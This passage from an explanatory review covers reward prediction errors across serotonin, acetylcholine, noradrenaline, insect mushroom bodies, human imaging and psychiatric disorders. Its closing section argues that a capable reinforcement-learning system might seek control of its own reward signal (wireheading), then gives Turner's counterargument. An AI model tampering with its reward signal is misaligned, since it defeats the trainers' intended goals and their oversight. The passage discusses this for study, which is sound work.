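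The mice also drank less sugar water when the team blunted both responses, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*. Daniel Cardozo Pinto thinks this means they found the sugar less pleasurable. Drinking measures how much mice pursue sugar more than how much they like it, so a taste reactivity test would be better evidence. The result also leaves open whether the mice learned badly because they lacked a teaching signal or because the reward was weaker.

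Serotonin here restrains reward learning, which is a narrower role than signaling punishment. Ilana Witten doubts that it does so throughout the brain, because serotonin also inhibits the lateral habenula, and that should increase dopamine activity. The evidence conflicts even within the striatum. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* reports that serotonin rose before a reward and after a cue for it, and rose more for rewards the animal valued more.

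Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They propose that serotonin neurons receive a signal of value but adapt to it. In simplified form:

activity = value − slow average of recent activity

Suppose a cue raises value from 0 to 1, and value stays there until the reward. Activity jumps to 1, then falls to 0.5 as the average rises. A TD error with little discounting would return to 0 during the wait. If a cue instead predicts an air puff, value drops to −1 and activity settles at −0.5. When the puff ends, value returns to 0 and activity jumps to 0.5, above its resting level. Serotonin neurons can therefore fire after a punishment even though they encode value. They should also respond more to a surprising reward than to an expected one, because the surprising reward changes value more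 abruptly.

This theory explains recordings from the raphe better than the opponent theory does, but it doesn't explain why serotonin falls in the accumbens when an animal receives a reward. The serotonin neurons that project there may differ from the rest, or local circuits may control serotonin release. A follow-up, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, applies this theory to single cells. One of its reviewers objected that it confuses motivation with reward history, because it estimates a mouse's thirst from the reward already consumed.

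### Acetylcholine and the pause

The striatum's cholinergic interneurons fire steadily at rest. When an animal receives a reward or a cue that predicts one, many of them fire a short burst, pause, and then rebound. The pause grows longer and deeper as the animal learns what the cue predicts, according to *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction*. Dopamine usually surges at about the same time.

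Acetylcholine opposes some of the chemical reactions that dopamine starts inside D1 neurons. A pause might therefore lift a restraint, so that dopamine can change recently active synapses only while acetylcholine is low. In the three-factor rule, this would add a gate:

change in strength = learning rate × eligibility trace × dopamine signal × gate

The gate would be near 1 during a pause and near 0 the rest of the time. This would make acetylcholine part of the effective learning rate, much as Doya proposed. Unlike in Doya's proposal, the rate would change within a fraction of a second, and learning would be fastest when acetylcholine was lowest.

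A gate could also act as the switch between learning and performance that Berke suggested. In *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving*, Jang, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine and acetylcholine in the dorsomedial striatum of rats making decisions for reward. When dopamine rose after a dip in acetylcholine, the size of the rise predicted the rat's later behaviour and the firing of striatal neurons on later trials. When dopamine rose before the dip, the size of the rise predicted neither. When the rise coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, its size predicted how vigorously the rat turned.

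A gate should produce this pattern, but the evidence is correlational. To test causation, an experimenter would have to shift the pause without changing dopamine and see whether learning changed. The gate also can't work the same way throughout the striatum. *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors* reports that in the dorsolateral striatum of rats, a cue to start moving caused a burst and a pause in the interneurons, followed by a dopamine pulse unrelated to reward prediction error.

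### Whether the two chemicals drive each other

Dopamine could cause the pause, since it inhibits cholinergic interneurons through their D2 receptors. Acetylcholine could also cause dopamine release through nicotinic receptors, or a third input could control the timing of both signals.

Anne Krok, Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues (2023) found that mice produce the pattern without a reward. Dopamine and acetylcholine in the dorsal striatum rose and fell about twice a second, in the same relation to each other as when mice get a reward, whether the mice ran or stood still (Neuroscience News, *Dopamine's Role in Unrewarded Learning*). Krok and colleagues concluded that neither chemical drives the other. The dopamine rhythm came from the midbrain cells, and the acetylcholine rhythm came from glutamate inputs that made the interneurons fire together.

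Chantranupong and colleagues agreed that dopamine doesn't depend on acetylcholine in the ventrolateral striatum, but unlike Krok and colleagues, they found that acetylcholine depends partly on dopamine. When they removed D2 receptors from the interneurons alone, acetylcholine no longer dipped when dopamine rose, and the mice became worse at switching ports after some sequences of outcomes. Inputs from the cortex and thalamus also drove acetylcholine. Krok and colleagues studied a spontaneous rhythm, while Chantranupong and colleagues studied a task with choices and rewards, and dopamine's inhibition of acetylcholine release may matter more when dopamine changes are large.

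*Dopamine and acetylcholine correlations in the nucleus accumbens depend on behavioral task* (2025) found no fixed relation between the two signals. As rats worked for reward, dopamine and acetylcholine rose together in some phases of the task, moved in opposite directions in others, and were unrelated in the rest. Dopamine ramped up as the rats approached reward, without a matching change in acetylcholine, which is further evidence against the idea that interneurons produce the ramp.

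Location probably explains much of the disagreement. In *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement*, Bouabid, Vu and colleagues used arrays of tiny fibres to measure both chemicals across the whole striatum. The two changed in opposite directions mostly in one hotspot, at the front of the dorsolateral striatum. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* reports that activity in D1 neurons also produced the acetylcholine pause in the dorsomedial striatum. When the experimenters delayed the reward, the acetylcholine signal shifted in time but the dopamine signal did not.

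### Noradrenaline and surprise

A learner that meets an unexpected outcome has to decide whether it happened by chance or because the world has changed. If food follows a cue 75 percent of the time, one missing reward is weak evidence of a change. Five in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand runs of five trials, so the old rule has probably stopped applying.

Angela Yu and Peter Dayan (2005) called the familiar unreliability of a cue expected uncertainty, and proposed that acetylcholine signals it. Unexpected uncertainty arises when outcomes are too surprising for the familiar unreliability to explain, and they proposed that noradrenaline signals that. The two should have opposite effects on learning. For a learner that tracks a changing average, the best learning rate is:

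learning rate = uncertainty about the average / (uncertainty about the average + noise in single outcomes)

Both quantities are variances. If the uncertainty is 1 and the noise is 9, the learning rate is 0.1. If single outcomes become noisier and the noise rises to 19, the rate should fall to 0.05, because each outcome carries less information. If instead the world seems to have changed and the uncertainty about the average jumps to 27, the rate should rise to 0.75, because the old estimate is now unreliable. Noradrenaline would then help set the learning rate, which Doya assigned to acetylcholine alone.

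*Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* tested how methylphenidate affects learning in 102 people, using rewards whose odds were stable in some phases and changed often in others. The drug made people raise their learning rate more when the odds were changing. Because methylphenidate raises both noradrenaline and dopamine, the study can't show which was responsible.

Even a well-tuned learning rate can be a disadvantage in a competitive game. Aloor, Gauld and colleagues (2025) trained mice to play matching pennies against a computer by licking left or right. The computer predicted each mouse's next choice from patterns in its past choices and rewards. A mouse that repeats whatever was just rewarded, as prediction-error learning encourages, will soon lose. Its best strategy is to choose left or right at random with equal probability.

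Aloor, Sit and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games* that the mice moved towards this strategy with practice. Their cortex still responded strongly to each reward, so they had not become random by losing track of reward. The strength of this response predicted the next choice when the mice were following rewards, but not when they were choosing unpredictably. *Keeping your opponent guessing* (2026), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where the team works, adds that dopamine followed the outcome of each trial, while noradrenaline reflected information over a longer timescale. An animal would need a slower signal to judge whether its whole strategy is still working, though that signal need not represent surprise.

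In *Frontal noradrenergic and cholinergic transients exhibit distinct spatiotemporal dynamics during competitive decision-making*, Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2025) stimulated noradrenaline and acetylcholine inputs to the premotor cortex of mice playing the same game. The mice switched sides more often when the noradrenaline inputs were stimulated, but not when the acetylcholine inputs were. This gives some support to Doya's link between noradrenaline and the randomness of choice, but only if more noradrenaline means a lower inverse temperature. More switching also doesn't necessarily mean more randomness, since a mouse that always alternates is perfectly predictable.

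Doya's one-to-one assignment now looks too simple. For each chemical, at least one experiment has found an effect on something like the setting Doya assigned to it, but each also affects other settings, and its effects differ between brain regions.

### How a fly learns about a smell

In the fruit fly, researchers can follow a teaching signal to particular synapses. The fly learns about odours in the mushroom body, where they are represented by about 2,000 Kenyon cells, a type of neuron, on each side of the brain. About one in 20 of these cells responds to any given odour. Because different odours activate mostly different cells, learning about one odour has little effect on the others.

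The Kenyon cells' axons run through 15 compartments. Each compartment has its own output neurons, which push the fly towards approach or avoidance, and its own dopamine neurons. According to Asterisk, there are about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each reaching different compartments.

Dopamine here usually weakens the active synapses, so an insect learns to like an odour by weakening the odour's drive to avoidance. Suppose an odour at first drives the approach and avoidance outputs equally, at 10 each. Sugar activates dopamine neurons in compartments whose outputs promote avoidance. If the odour is present, its synapses there weaken and avoidance falls to 4, leaving approach ahead by 6. An electric shock activates dopamine neurons in compartments whose outputs promote approach, so approach weakens instead. Toshihide Hige and colleagues (2015) showed the weakening directly. After they paired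 an odour with light-driven activity in a dopamine neuron, the odour drove the output neuron of that compartment much less.

Annie Handler and colleagues (2019) found that synapses weakened when an odour came just before dopamine and strengthened when it came just after. An odour that arrives as a shock ends can therefore become attractive.

### One neuron in the honeybee

A hungry honeybee extends its tongue when sugar touches its antennae. If an odour precedes the sugar a few times, the bee starts to extend its tongue to the odour. In 1993 Martin Hammer found a single neuron, VUMmx1, that responds to sugar and branches widely through the bee's smell pathway on both sides of the brain. When he presented an odour and then injected current into this neuron to make it fire, without giving any sugar, the bees later extended their tongues to the odour. They did not learn when the neuron fired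 before the odour.

VUMmx1 releases octopamine, a close chemical relative of noradrenaline. For some years researchers thought that insects learned about reward through octopamine and about punishment through dopamine. In 2012 the laboratories of Scott Waddell and Hiromu Tanimoto showed that dopamine neurons also signal sugar reward in flies, and that octopamine acts partly through these neurons.

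### Whether insects compute prediction errors

Hammer's neuron looks like a prediction-error neuron in some respects. After training, it responded to the learned odour, and it responded less to sugar that followed this odour than to unexpected sugar.

Behavioural experiments have had less consistent results. Kanta Terao, Yukihisa Matsumoto and Makoto Mizunami (2015) found blocking in crickets trained with water. Experiments on honeybees have produced both positive and negative results. Björn Brembs and Martin Heisenberg (2001) found no blocking in flies learning about visual patterns, and a later test with odours found none either. A fly that weakened synapses whenever sugar activated its dopamine neurons would show no blocking, because it would learn as much from expected sugar as from unexpected sugar.

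But flies do respond to missing outcomes. Johannes Felsenberg, Waddell and colleagues (2018) studied flies that had learned to avoid an odour paired with shock. When the odour came without the shock, dopamine neurons that normally signal reward became active and formed a second memory that opposed the first. In the earlier numerical example, a fly that had learned to like an odour would lose its preference if approach also fell from 10 to 4, without either memory having to disappear.

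In mammals, one dopamine neuron can signal a negative error by pausing. Flies seem to signal some negative errors by activating a different neuron with the opposite effect, which gets around the fact that a slowly firing neuron can't reduce its firing by much. The circuit could support this, because output neurons send signals back to dopamine neurons, and those signals could carry the fly's current prediction. James Bennett, Andrew Philippides and Thomas Nowotny (2021) built a model on these connections in which dopamine neurons compute full prediction errors. It is still uncertain whether real fly neurons do this or mostly signal the reward itself and correct mistakes only when an outcome fails to arrive.

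The honeybee's VUMmx1 is close to a single broadcast signal, and firing it was enough to teach the bee about an odour. The fly's mushroom body shows that an animal can also learn from many local signals, each carrying different information. A fly learns to approach an odour when dopamine is released in one compartment and to avoid it when dopamine is released in another, depending on which output neuron loses its input. Similarly, dopamine in mice has opposite effects in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum. Insects and mammals have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In both, what an animal learns depends on which synapses the dopamine reaches and what their output neurons do, as well as on the amount of dopamine.

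## Prediction errors in people, from mood to illness

Most evidence about prediction errors in people comes from functional MRI. The usual method starts with a learning model. Suppose a person keeps choosing a picture that sometimes pays £1, and the model starts with an expected value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.3. If the person wins twice and then gets nothing, the model's errors are 1, 0.7 and −0.51. The analyst places each error at the moment of its outcome and spreads it over several seconds to match the slow response of blood flow. A regression then finds the parts of the brain where the signal rose and fell in proportion to the errors.

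A good match between brain activity and prediction errors can mislead, because a brain area that only registered wins would follow the pattern 1, 1, 0, which correlates with the errors. Different learning models also produce highly correlated errors, as *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* points out, so a good fit may not show which model is right.

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, avoided choosing a model. They tested conditions that every reward prediction error must meet, whatever the learning rule. For people who win or lose money in lotteries with known odds, the conditions are:

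- If a win produces more activity than a loss in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery where both are possible.
- If a win produces more activity in lottery A than in lottery B, a loss must also produce more activity in A than in B.
- A certain win and a certain loss must produce the same activity, because neither is a surprise.

An area that responded only to wins would fail the last condition. Activity in the striatum met all three conditions, but activity in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex, did not, so no reward prediction error can explain it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula's activity reflects how salient an outcome is.

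*Meta-analysis of human prediction error for incentives, perception, cognition, and action* (Corlett, Mollick and Kober, 2022) combined 263 papers with 6,454 participants. Prediction errors about rewards and about punishments both engaged the midbrain and striatum. Many of the papers covered only those regions, which could make the result seem more consistent than it is, but whole-brain analyses showed the same areas. The striatum also responded to unexpected sights and sounds unrelated to reward. A striatal response to surprise in a scan is therefore weak evidence of a *reward* prediction error unless the experiment rules out other kinds.

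### Recording from patients during surgery

Surgeons sometimes treat Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes deep in the brain while the patient is awake. In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra of ten patients during such operations as they played a card game for imaginary money. *A computational approach to “free will” constrained by the games we play* describes this as one of the first such recordings. Probable dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected gains than after unexpected losses, with no such difference for expected gains and losses.

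In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (2016), Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine release itself in seventeen patients with Parkinson's disease as they repeatedly chose what share of their money to invest in a market and then saw the price change. *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum* (Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague, 2016) compared these recordings with scans of 54 other people who had played nearly the same game.

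Dopamine was higher after positive errors than after negative ones when patients had invested at least 90 percent of their money, and lower when they had invested half or less. The blood-oxygen signal was higher after positive errors when people had invested little. When they had invested nearly everything, the signal did not reverse, and it showed no clear difference between positive and negative errors of moderate size.

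Kishida and colleagues explain the reversal by what the patient could have earned. Suppose someone with $100 invests $20 and the price rises by 10 percent. The person gains $2 but misses the $8 that the other $80 would have earned. If the price falls by 10 percent, the person loses $2 but avoids losing another $8. A signal that combined the actual result with the missed gain or avoided loss would be lower after the rise than after the fall. If the person had invested all $100, there would be no missed gain or avoided loss, and the signal would reflect only the actual result.

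The mismatch with the scans might be due to the patients' illness, which affects dopamine, although the patients invested much as healthy people did. Lohrenz and colleagues also cite a rat experiment that gives a more general reason to expect mismatches. Making dopamine neurons fire raised the blood-oxygen signal in the striatum, but stimulating the prefrontal cortex at the same time dampened this response.

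*Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from three patients with essential tremor, which, unlike Parkinson's disease, probably doesn't involve dopamine. The patients learned which options tended to win or lose a dollar while the researchers used voltammetry to measure dopamine in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum. Dopamine levels reflected prediction errors about both rewards and punishments. The results favoured a model in which separate systems learn about gains and losses, so that escaping a loss is not simply equivalent to a gain. With only three patients, it is hard to know how general these results are.

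Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, have since found a way to measure fast dopamine signals in healthy people through the lining of the nose. As people learned to predict a drink or money, the largest dopamine responses moved from the reward to the cue. The responses adjusted quickly when the size or timing of the money changed without warning. Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern, but midbrain dopamine neurons are not known to send axons to the nose. Researchers can't use the nasal signal as a measure of dopamine in the striatum until they compare the two directly.

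### Changing dopamine with drugs

Researchers can use drugs to test whether dopamine affects learning in people, though much less precisely than they can with light in mice. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, gave 13 people levodopa to raise their dopamine and 13 others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 took a placebo in an earlier part of the study. Everyone repeatedly chose one picture from a pair. In one pair, choosing one picture won £1 on 80 percent of trials and choosing the other won £1 on 20 percent. In another pair, the choices lost £1 with the same probabilities.

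People on levodopa won an average of £66.70, against £61.00 on haloperidol. Losses did not differ significantly between the two drugs (£26.70 and £28.90). The striatum's responses to prediction errors about gains were also larger on levodopa. Judging by these responses, winning £1 was worth £1.29 on levodopa and £0.71 on haloperidol, compared with £1 on placebo. When Pessiglione and colleagues put these values into their learning model, it reproduced the difference in choices.

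The study became highly influential, but *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* (Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues, 2023) failed to replicate its main result. Chakroun and colleagues gave 31 men each drug and a placebo in separate sessions, at somewhat higher doses. The men chose the better picture on 84 percent of trials with either drug and 87 percent with placebo, and the drugs had no clear effect on the brain's error signals. The experiment left out the pictures that lost money, which might partly explain the difference. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* adds to the doubt by reporting that levodopa weakened the response to positive errors in the ventral striatum of young men.

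Both drugs lowered the men's decision threshold, the amount of evidence they needed before choosing. Haloperidol is a dopamine blocker, but a low dose may mainly block receptors on the dopamine neurons themselves. These receptors restrain dopamine release, so blocking them raises dopamine, which could explain why haloperidol had the same effect as the dopamine booster. The result fits other evidence that dopamine affects how readily people and animals act, and it gives a reason to doubt that a given change in choices under these drugs comes from learning.

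### When an expected shock does not come

Prediction errors may also help people lose their fears. If someone expects a shock and none comes, the outcome is better than expected. *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear* (Nio, Pais Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports brain scans of 43 people over three days. On the first day, one of two shapes always came before a shock to the hand. On the second day, the shocks stopped. The VTA became active when the first expected shocks did not come, and so did the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Activity in the two regions was also more closely coupled at these moments.

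A reward-like error signal could thus help people learn that a cue has become safe, which is the aim of exposure therapy for anxiety. But on the first day, part of the VTA responded more to the shape that predicted shock than to the safe one, whereas a reward prediction error should fall when a cue predicts a shock. The scan may have mixed the activity of different cells, or the VTA may have responded to the importance of both the cue and the missing shock.

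### Mood and recent errors

In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked 26 people in a laboratory to choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every few trials, the participants rated how happy they were. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the equation that predicted the ratings:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × sum of CR + w₂ × sum of EV + w₃ × sum of RPE

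CR is a certain reward the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus that average. In each sum, a forgetting factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each event once for every trial since. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline mood. The same equation predicted the ratings of 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. Their happiness depended less on their total winnings than on how recent results compared with expectations.

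The table shows what happens when two people each win £10 from a gamble, if w₂ is 0.4 and w₃ is 0.6.

| Gamble | Average payoff | Happiness added before the outcome | Error after winning £10 | Happiness added after the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £10 or nothing | £5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Win £10 or lose £6 | £2 | 0.8 | 8 | 5.6 |

The same £10 feels better when the person expected less, because the prediction error carries more weight than the expectation. But the lower expectation also makes the wait less pleasant. Neither effect lasts long. If γ is 0.6, the 5.6 points shrink to about 1.2 after three trials.

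According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, Rutledge and colleagues also found that activity in the ventral striatum predicted happiness, and that a drug that raised dopamine made prediction errors affect happiness more. But recent outcomes explain only part of how people feel. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, a similar equation based on recent rewards explained an average of 26 percent of the variation in each person's ratings.

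Mood may depend on prediction errors about the chance of reward rather than its amount. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it, so only the chance was worth learning. Participants' happiness followed their prediction errors about that chance. For someone who thinks an option wins half the time, a win should therefore lift mood by about the same amount whether the prize is large or small.

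Eran Eldar and Yael Niv (2015) proposed that mood also changes how people experience later rewards. In a simplified form of their model:

new mood = old mood + mood rate × (error − old mood)

perceived reward = reward × f^mood

Mood is thus a running average of recent errors. If f is 1.5 and the mood rate is 0.5, an unexpected win that produces an error of 1 raises mood from 0 to 0.5, and a reward of 1 then feels like 1.22. If the person learns to expect 1.22 and mood then returns to 0, the same reward produces an error of −0.22, which pushes mood below 0. A person with a high f could swing repeatedly between good and bad moods even if the rewards never changed.

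To test this, Eldar and Niv had people play slot machines before and after a wheel of fortune produced a large win or loss. Although the machines paid equally well, people who described their moods as unstable later preferred those they had played after a win or before a loss on the wheel. This bias may usually be helpful. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argued that when many rewards improve together, as fruit does across a forest in spring, a good mood lets an animal raise its expectations of every tree without sampling each one.

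### Schizophrenia and false significance

People developing psychosis often find that ordinary things, such as a stranger's cough, seem full of meaning. Shitij Kapur (2003) explained this through dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a related theory in which faulty prediction errors create false associations, and note that researchers still debate it. The argument has four steps:

1. The striatum releases too much dopamine during psychosis.
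2. Some of this dopamine comes at moments when nothing important has happened.
3. The dopamine makes whatever the person is perceiving seem significant.
4. The person looks for an explanation, which becomes a delusion.

There is good evidence that people with schizophrenia release too much dopamine in the striatum. Oliver Howes and colleagues (2012) combined PET studies and found that the striatum's capacity to make and release dopamine is considerably higher in patients. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, can cause psychosis, and nearly all antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine D2 receptors. However, patients whom these drugs don't help often make normal amounts of dopamine. Robert McCutcheon and colleagues (2018) found that the excess is greater in the dorsal striatum than in the ventral striatum, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest.

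Nobody has directly observed misplaced bursts in patients, because PET is too slow to detect them. The extra dopamine might come at the right moments but in excessive amounts, or it might be a steady rise.

Evidence about false significance is mixed. Graham Murray and colleagues (2008) scanned people with active psychosis and found weaker midbrain responses to reward prediction errors than in healthy people, but stronger responses to neutral events. Jonathan Roiser and colleagues (2009) measured how much importance people gave to irrelevant features of a picture. Overall, patients with schizophrenia gave these features no more importance than healthy people did, but patients with delusions gave them more than patients without. Most of these patients were taking antipsychotics, which could hide a difference. *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*, a review of brain imaging,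 notes that haloperidol may itself reduce error signals, citing the drug effects reported by Pessiglione and colleagues.

Katharina Schmack and colleagues (2021) found more direct evidence in mice trained to report whether they had heard a faint sound. Dopamine in the striatum was higher before the mice confidently reported a sound that wasn't there. Raising dopamine with light made these false reports more common, and haloperidol reversed the increase caused by another drug. These results support a causal link between dopamine and false perception, which is different from false significance.

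It is harder to explain why a delusion lasts. Suppose a misplaced dopamine burst, equivalent to a prediction error of 0.5, coincides with a neighbour's cough. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cough's value rises from 0 to 0.1. If the next cough comes without a burst, the error is −0.1 and the value falls to 0.08, so the false association should gradually disappear. A lasting delusion would need repeated bursts at the same kind of event, or some failure to learn when nothing happens. But once a person has explained the coughs as secret signals, the explanation may survive without further bursts. Kapur used this idea to explain why antipsychotics often take weeks to relieve delusions fully. On this account, the drugs stop new events from seeming significant, but patients still have to revise their old beliefs.

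### Depression

Many imaging studies have found weaker reward error signals in the ventral striatum of people with depression, and many behavioural studies have found that they learn less from good outcomes. But in a gambling task run by Rutledge and colleagues (2017), 32 people with depression had similar error signals in the ventral striatum to 20 people without it, and errors affected their happiness normally. Their baseline mood, w₀, was lower. Among 1,833 phone users, baseline mood was also lower in people with more depressive symptoms.

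Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Rutledge and colleagues showed participants the odds of each gamble, so participants didn't have to learn them. If depression mainly disrupts the learning of expectations, prediction errors could look weak in a learning task and normal when the expectations are given.

In *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose a theory to explain another puzzle. In rodents under chronic mild stress, more of the VTA's dopamine neurons stop firing, while the rest fire much as usual. Having fewer active neurons would explain weaker responses to reward, but it should also weaken the dip in dopamine after a bad outcome. Yet people with depression learn from bad outcomes about as well as others, or sometimes better.

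Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the neurons that fall silent are mainly the optimistic ones, which respond more steeply to good surprises. In the earlier example of distributional learning, three neurons predicted 2, 5 and 8 for an even chance of 0 or 10, an average of 5. Without the most optimistic neuron, the average is 3.5. All three neurons predict 5 for a certain reward of 5, so the person would now prefer the certain reward to the gamble. This matches evidence that people with depression tend to avoid risks. More experience wouldn't correct the pessimism, because the remaining neurons together give more weight to bad surprises than to good ones.

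The theory explains low mood by assuming that low expectations are unpleasant, as the w₂ term in the happiness equation implies. But the equation also implies that low expectations make good outcomes feel better, so low mood doesn't follow unless good surprises also lose much of their effect. Rutledge and colleagues found normal errors, which is evidence against such a loss, at least in their task. The most speculative part of the theory is the selective silencing of optimistic neurons. Botvinick and colleagues think a selective fault is biologically plausible, because D1 and D2 neurons seem to show the same division. Researchers could test for this fault by comparing the mix of optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons in stressed and unstressed animals.

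### Parkinson's disease and compulsive behaviour

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, especially in the substantia nigra. If people learn to repeat good choices from bursts of dopamine and to avoid bad ones from dips, patients should learn better from bad outcomes when off their medication. Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly (2004) tested this with pairs of symbols. In the easiest pair, A was correct 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. They then paired A and B with other symbols. Patients on medication were better at choosing A, and patients off medication were better at avoiding B.

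The medication may keep dopamine receptors active during a dip in dopamine, so the brain misses part of a negative error. But Frank and colleagues' patients learned and chose in the same medication state, so the study could not separate effects on learning from effects on choice. Tamara Shiner and colleagues (2012) separated the two stages and found that medication improved choices when patients took it for the test, whether or not they had taken it while learning. This result is closer to the opponent actor model's claim that dopamine at the moment of choice changes the weight of benefits and costs.

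Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or eating. The risk is highest with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found that 17.1 percent of those taking an agonist had such a disorder at the time, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that over five years about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed at least one disorder, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. The disorders tended to resolve after patients stopped taking the agonist.

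Missing negative prediction errors could make gambling seem profitable. Suppose a bet wins £10 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses £5, for an average loss of £1.25. A learner that gives positive and negative errors equal weight settles on a value of −£1.25. If a drug shrinks every negative error by 80 percent, the learned value settles at about +£4.40, where the upward and downward changes balance. The drugs could also make gambling cues more enticing without distorting what patients have learned about the odds. *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* links dopamine drugs to both weaker learning from negative feedback and greater impulsivity, so both explanations may apply.

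People without Parkinson's disease can develop the same compulsions when they take agonists for restless legs syndrome, or when they take aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly activates D2 receptors and competes with dopamine for them. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of 184 reported cases of compulsive behaviour with aripiprazole, 164 of which involved gambling. Most of these people had no history of the behaviour, and the urges stopped within days or weeks of lowering the dose or stopping the drug. Case reports can't show how common the problem is, but Mahyar Etminan and colleagues (2017) compared medical records and found that people taking aripiprazole were about five times as likely as others to be diagnosed with gambling disorder. Aripiprazole might keep D2 receptors partly active during dips in dopamine, much as the agonists do, but prescription records can't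 show whether that is why people begin to gamble.

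## From reward signal to learned motivation

Dopamine changes synapses, and those changes affect what an animal goes on to pursue, but the animal doesn't necessarily come to pursue dopamine or any other reward signal. Researchers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning disagree about the same question, whether a system comes to pursue the reward itself or only the things that led to it in training.

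People use the word "reward" for several things in this debate. The reward function computes how much primary reward an outcome earns. In a rat, it includes the circuits that respond to sugar on the tongue. In an AI system, it is often an automated grader that scores the system's output. The reward signal is the function's output at a given moment, the r in the temporal-difference error. Value is the learner's prediction of future reward, and a goal is an outcome that the learner plans and works for.

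Suppose a rat always finds food in the left arm of a maze. Its goal might be the left arm, the food or the reward signal that the food sets off. The three always occur together, so the rat behaves the same way whichever it wants. An experimenter can identify the goal only by separating the three, for example by moving the food or by delivering the signal without the food.

### The argument that a learner comes to want reward

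The argument has three premises:

1. Reward strengthens whatever came before it, including thoughts about reward.
2. A learner with a model of the world can represent its own reward, just as it represents food or walls.
3. A planner chooses whatever it predicts will yield the most reward.

If all three hold, a capable learner should try to take control of its own reward signal, whatever its trainers intended. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments on rats with wires in their brains.

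In Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, pressing the lever sent a current through an electrode in the rat's brain but produced no food. In *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, Vikram Gadagkar (2025) describes the rats as learning to press for a pulse of dopamine, although the current would have excited other neurons too. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that regulates hunger and other bodily needs, pressed for stimulation so much that they starved.

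Self-stimulation shows that a reward signal can train behaviour without its usual cause. It is weaker evidence that the rats wanted the signal itself. Pressing the lever is followed by a large reward signal, so ordinary temporal-difference learning would give the lever a high value even in a rat with no concept of reward. Rats also tend to stop pressing soon after the experimenter turns off the current, and may need the experimenter to give them a burst of stimulation before they start again. This looks more like a drive that each burst renews than a plan to obtain reward.

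A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back. Her requests for limits show that planning does not always favour the most reward. Her plans conflicted with her urge to use the stimulator, as often happens in addiction.

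The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. In a survey by Dan Weijers (2014), about 84 percent of people were against connecting to it. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, only about half chose to leave. So people seem to refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have.

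### Whether reward becomes the goal or only shapes it

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is usually not what a trained system aims at. Turner wrote that reward "chisels" computations into a learner by strengthening the thoughts and habits that led to it, which are mostly about the world. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, the reward strengthens the computations about rubbish and bins that the robot was running at the time. If the robot later learns that a button controls the reward, it has no history of acting to get reward. It also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change what it cares about and leave the rubbish on the floor.

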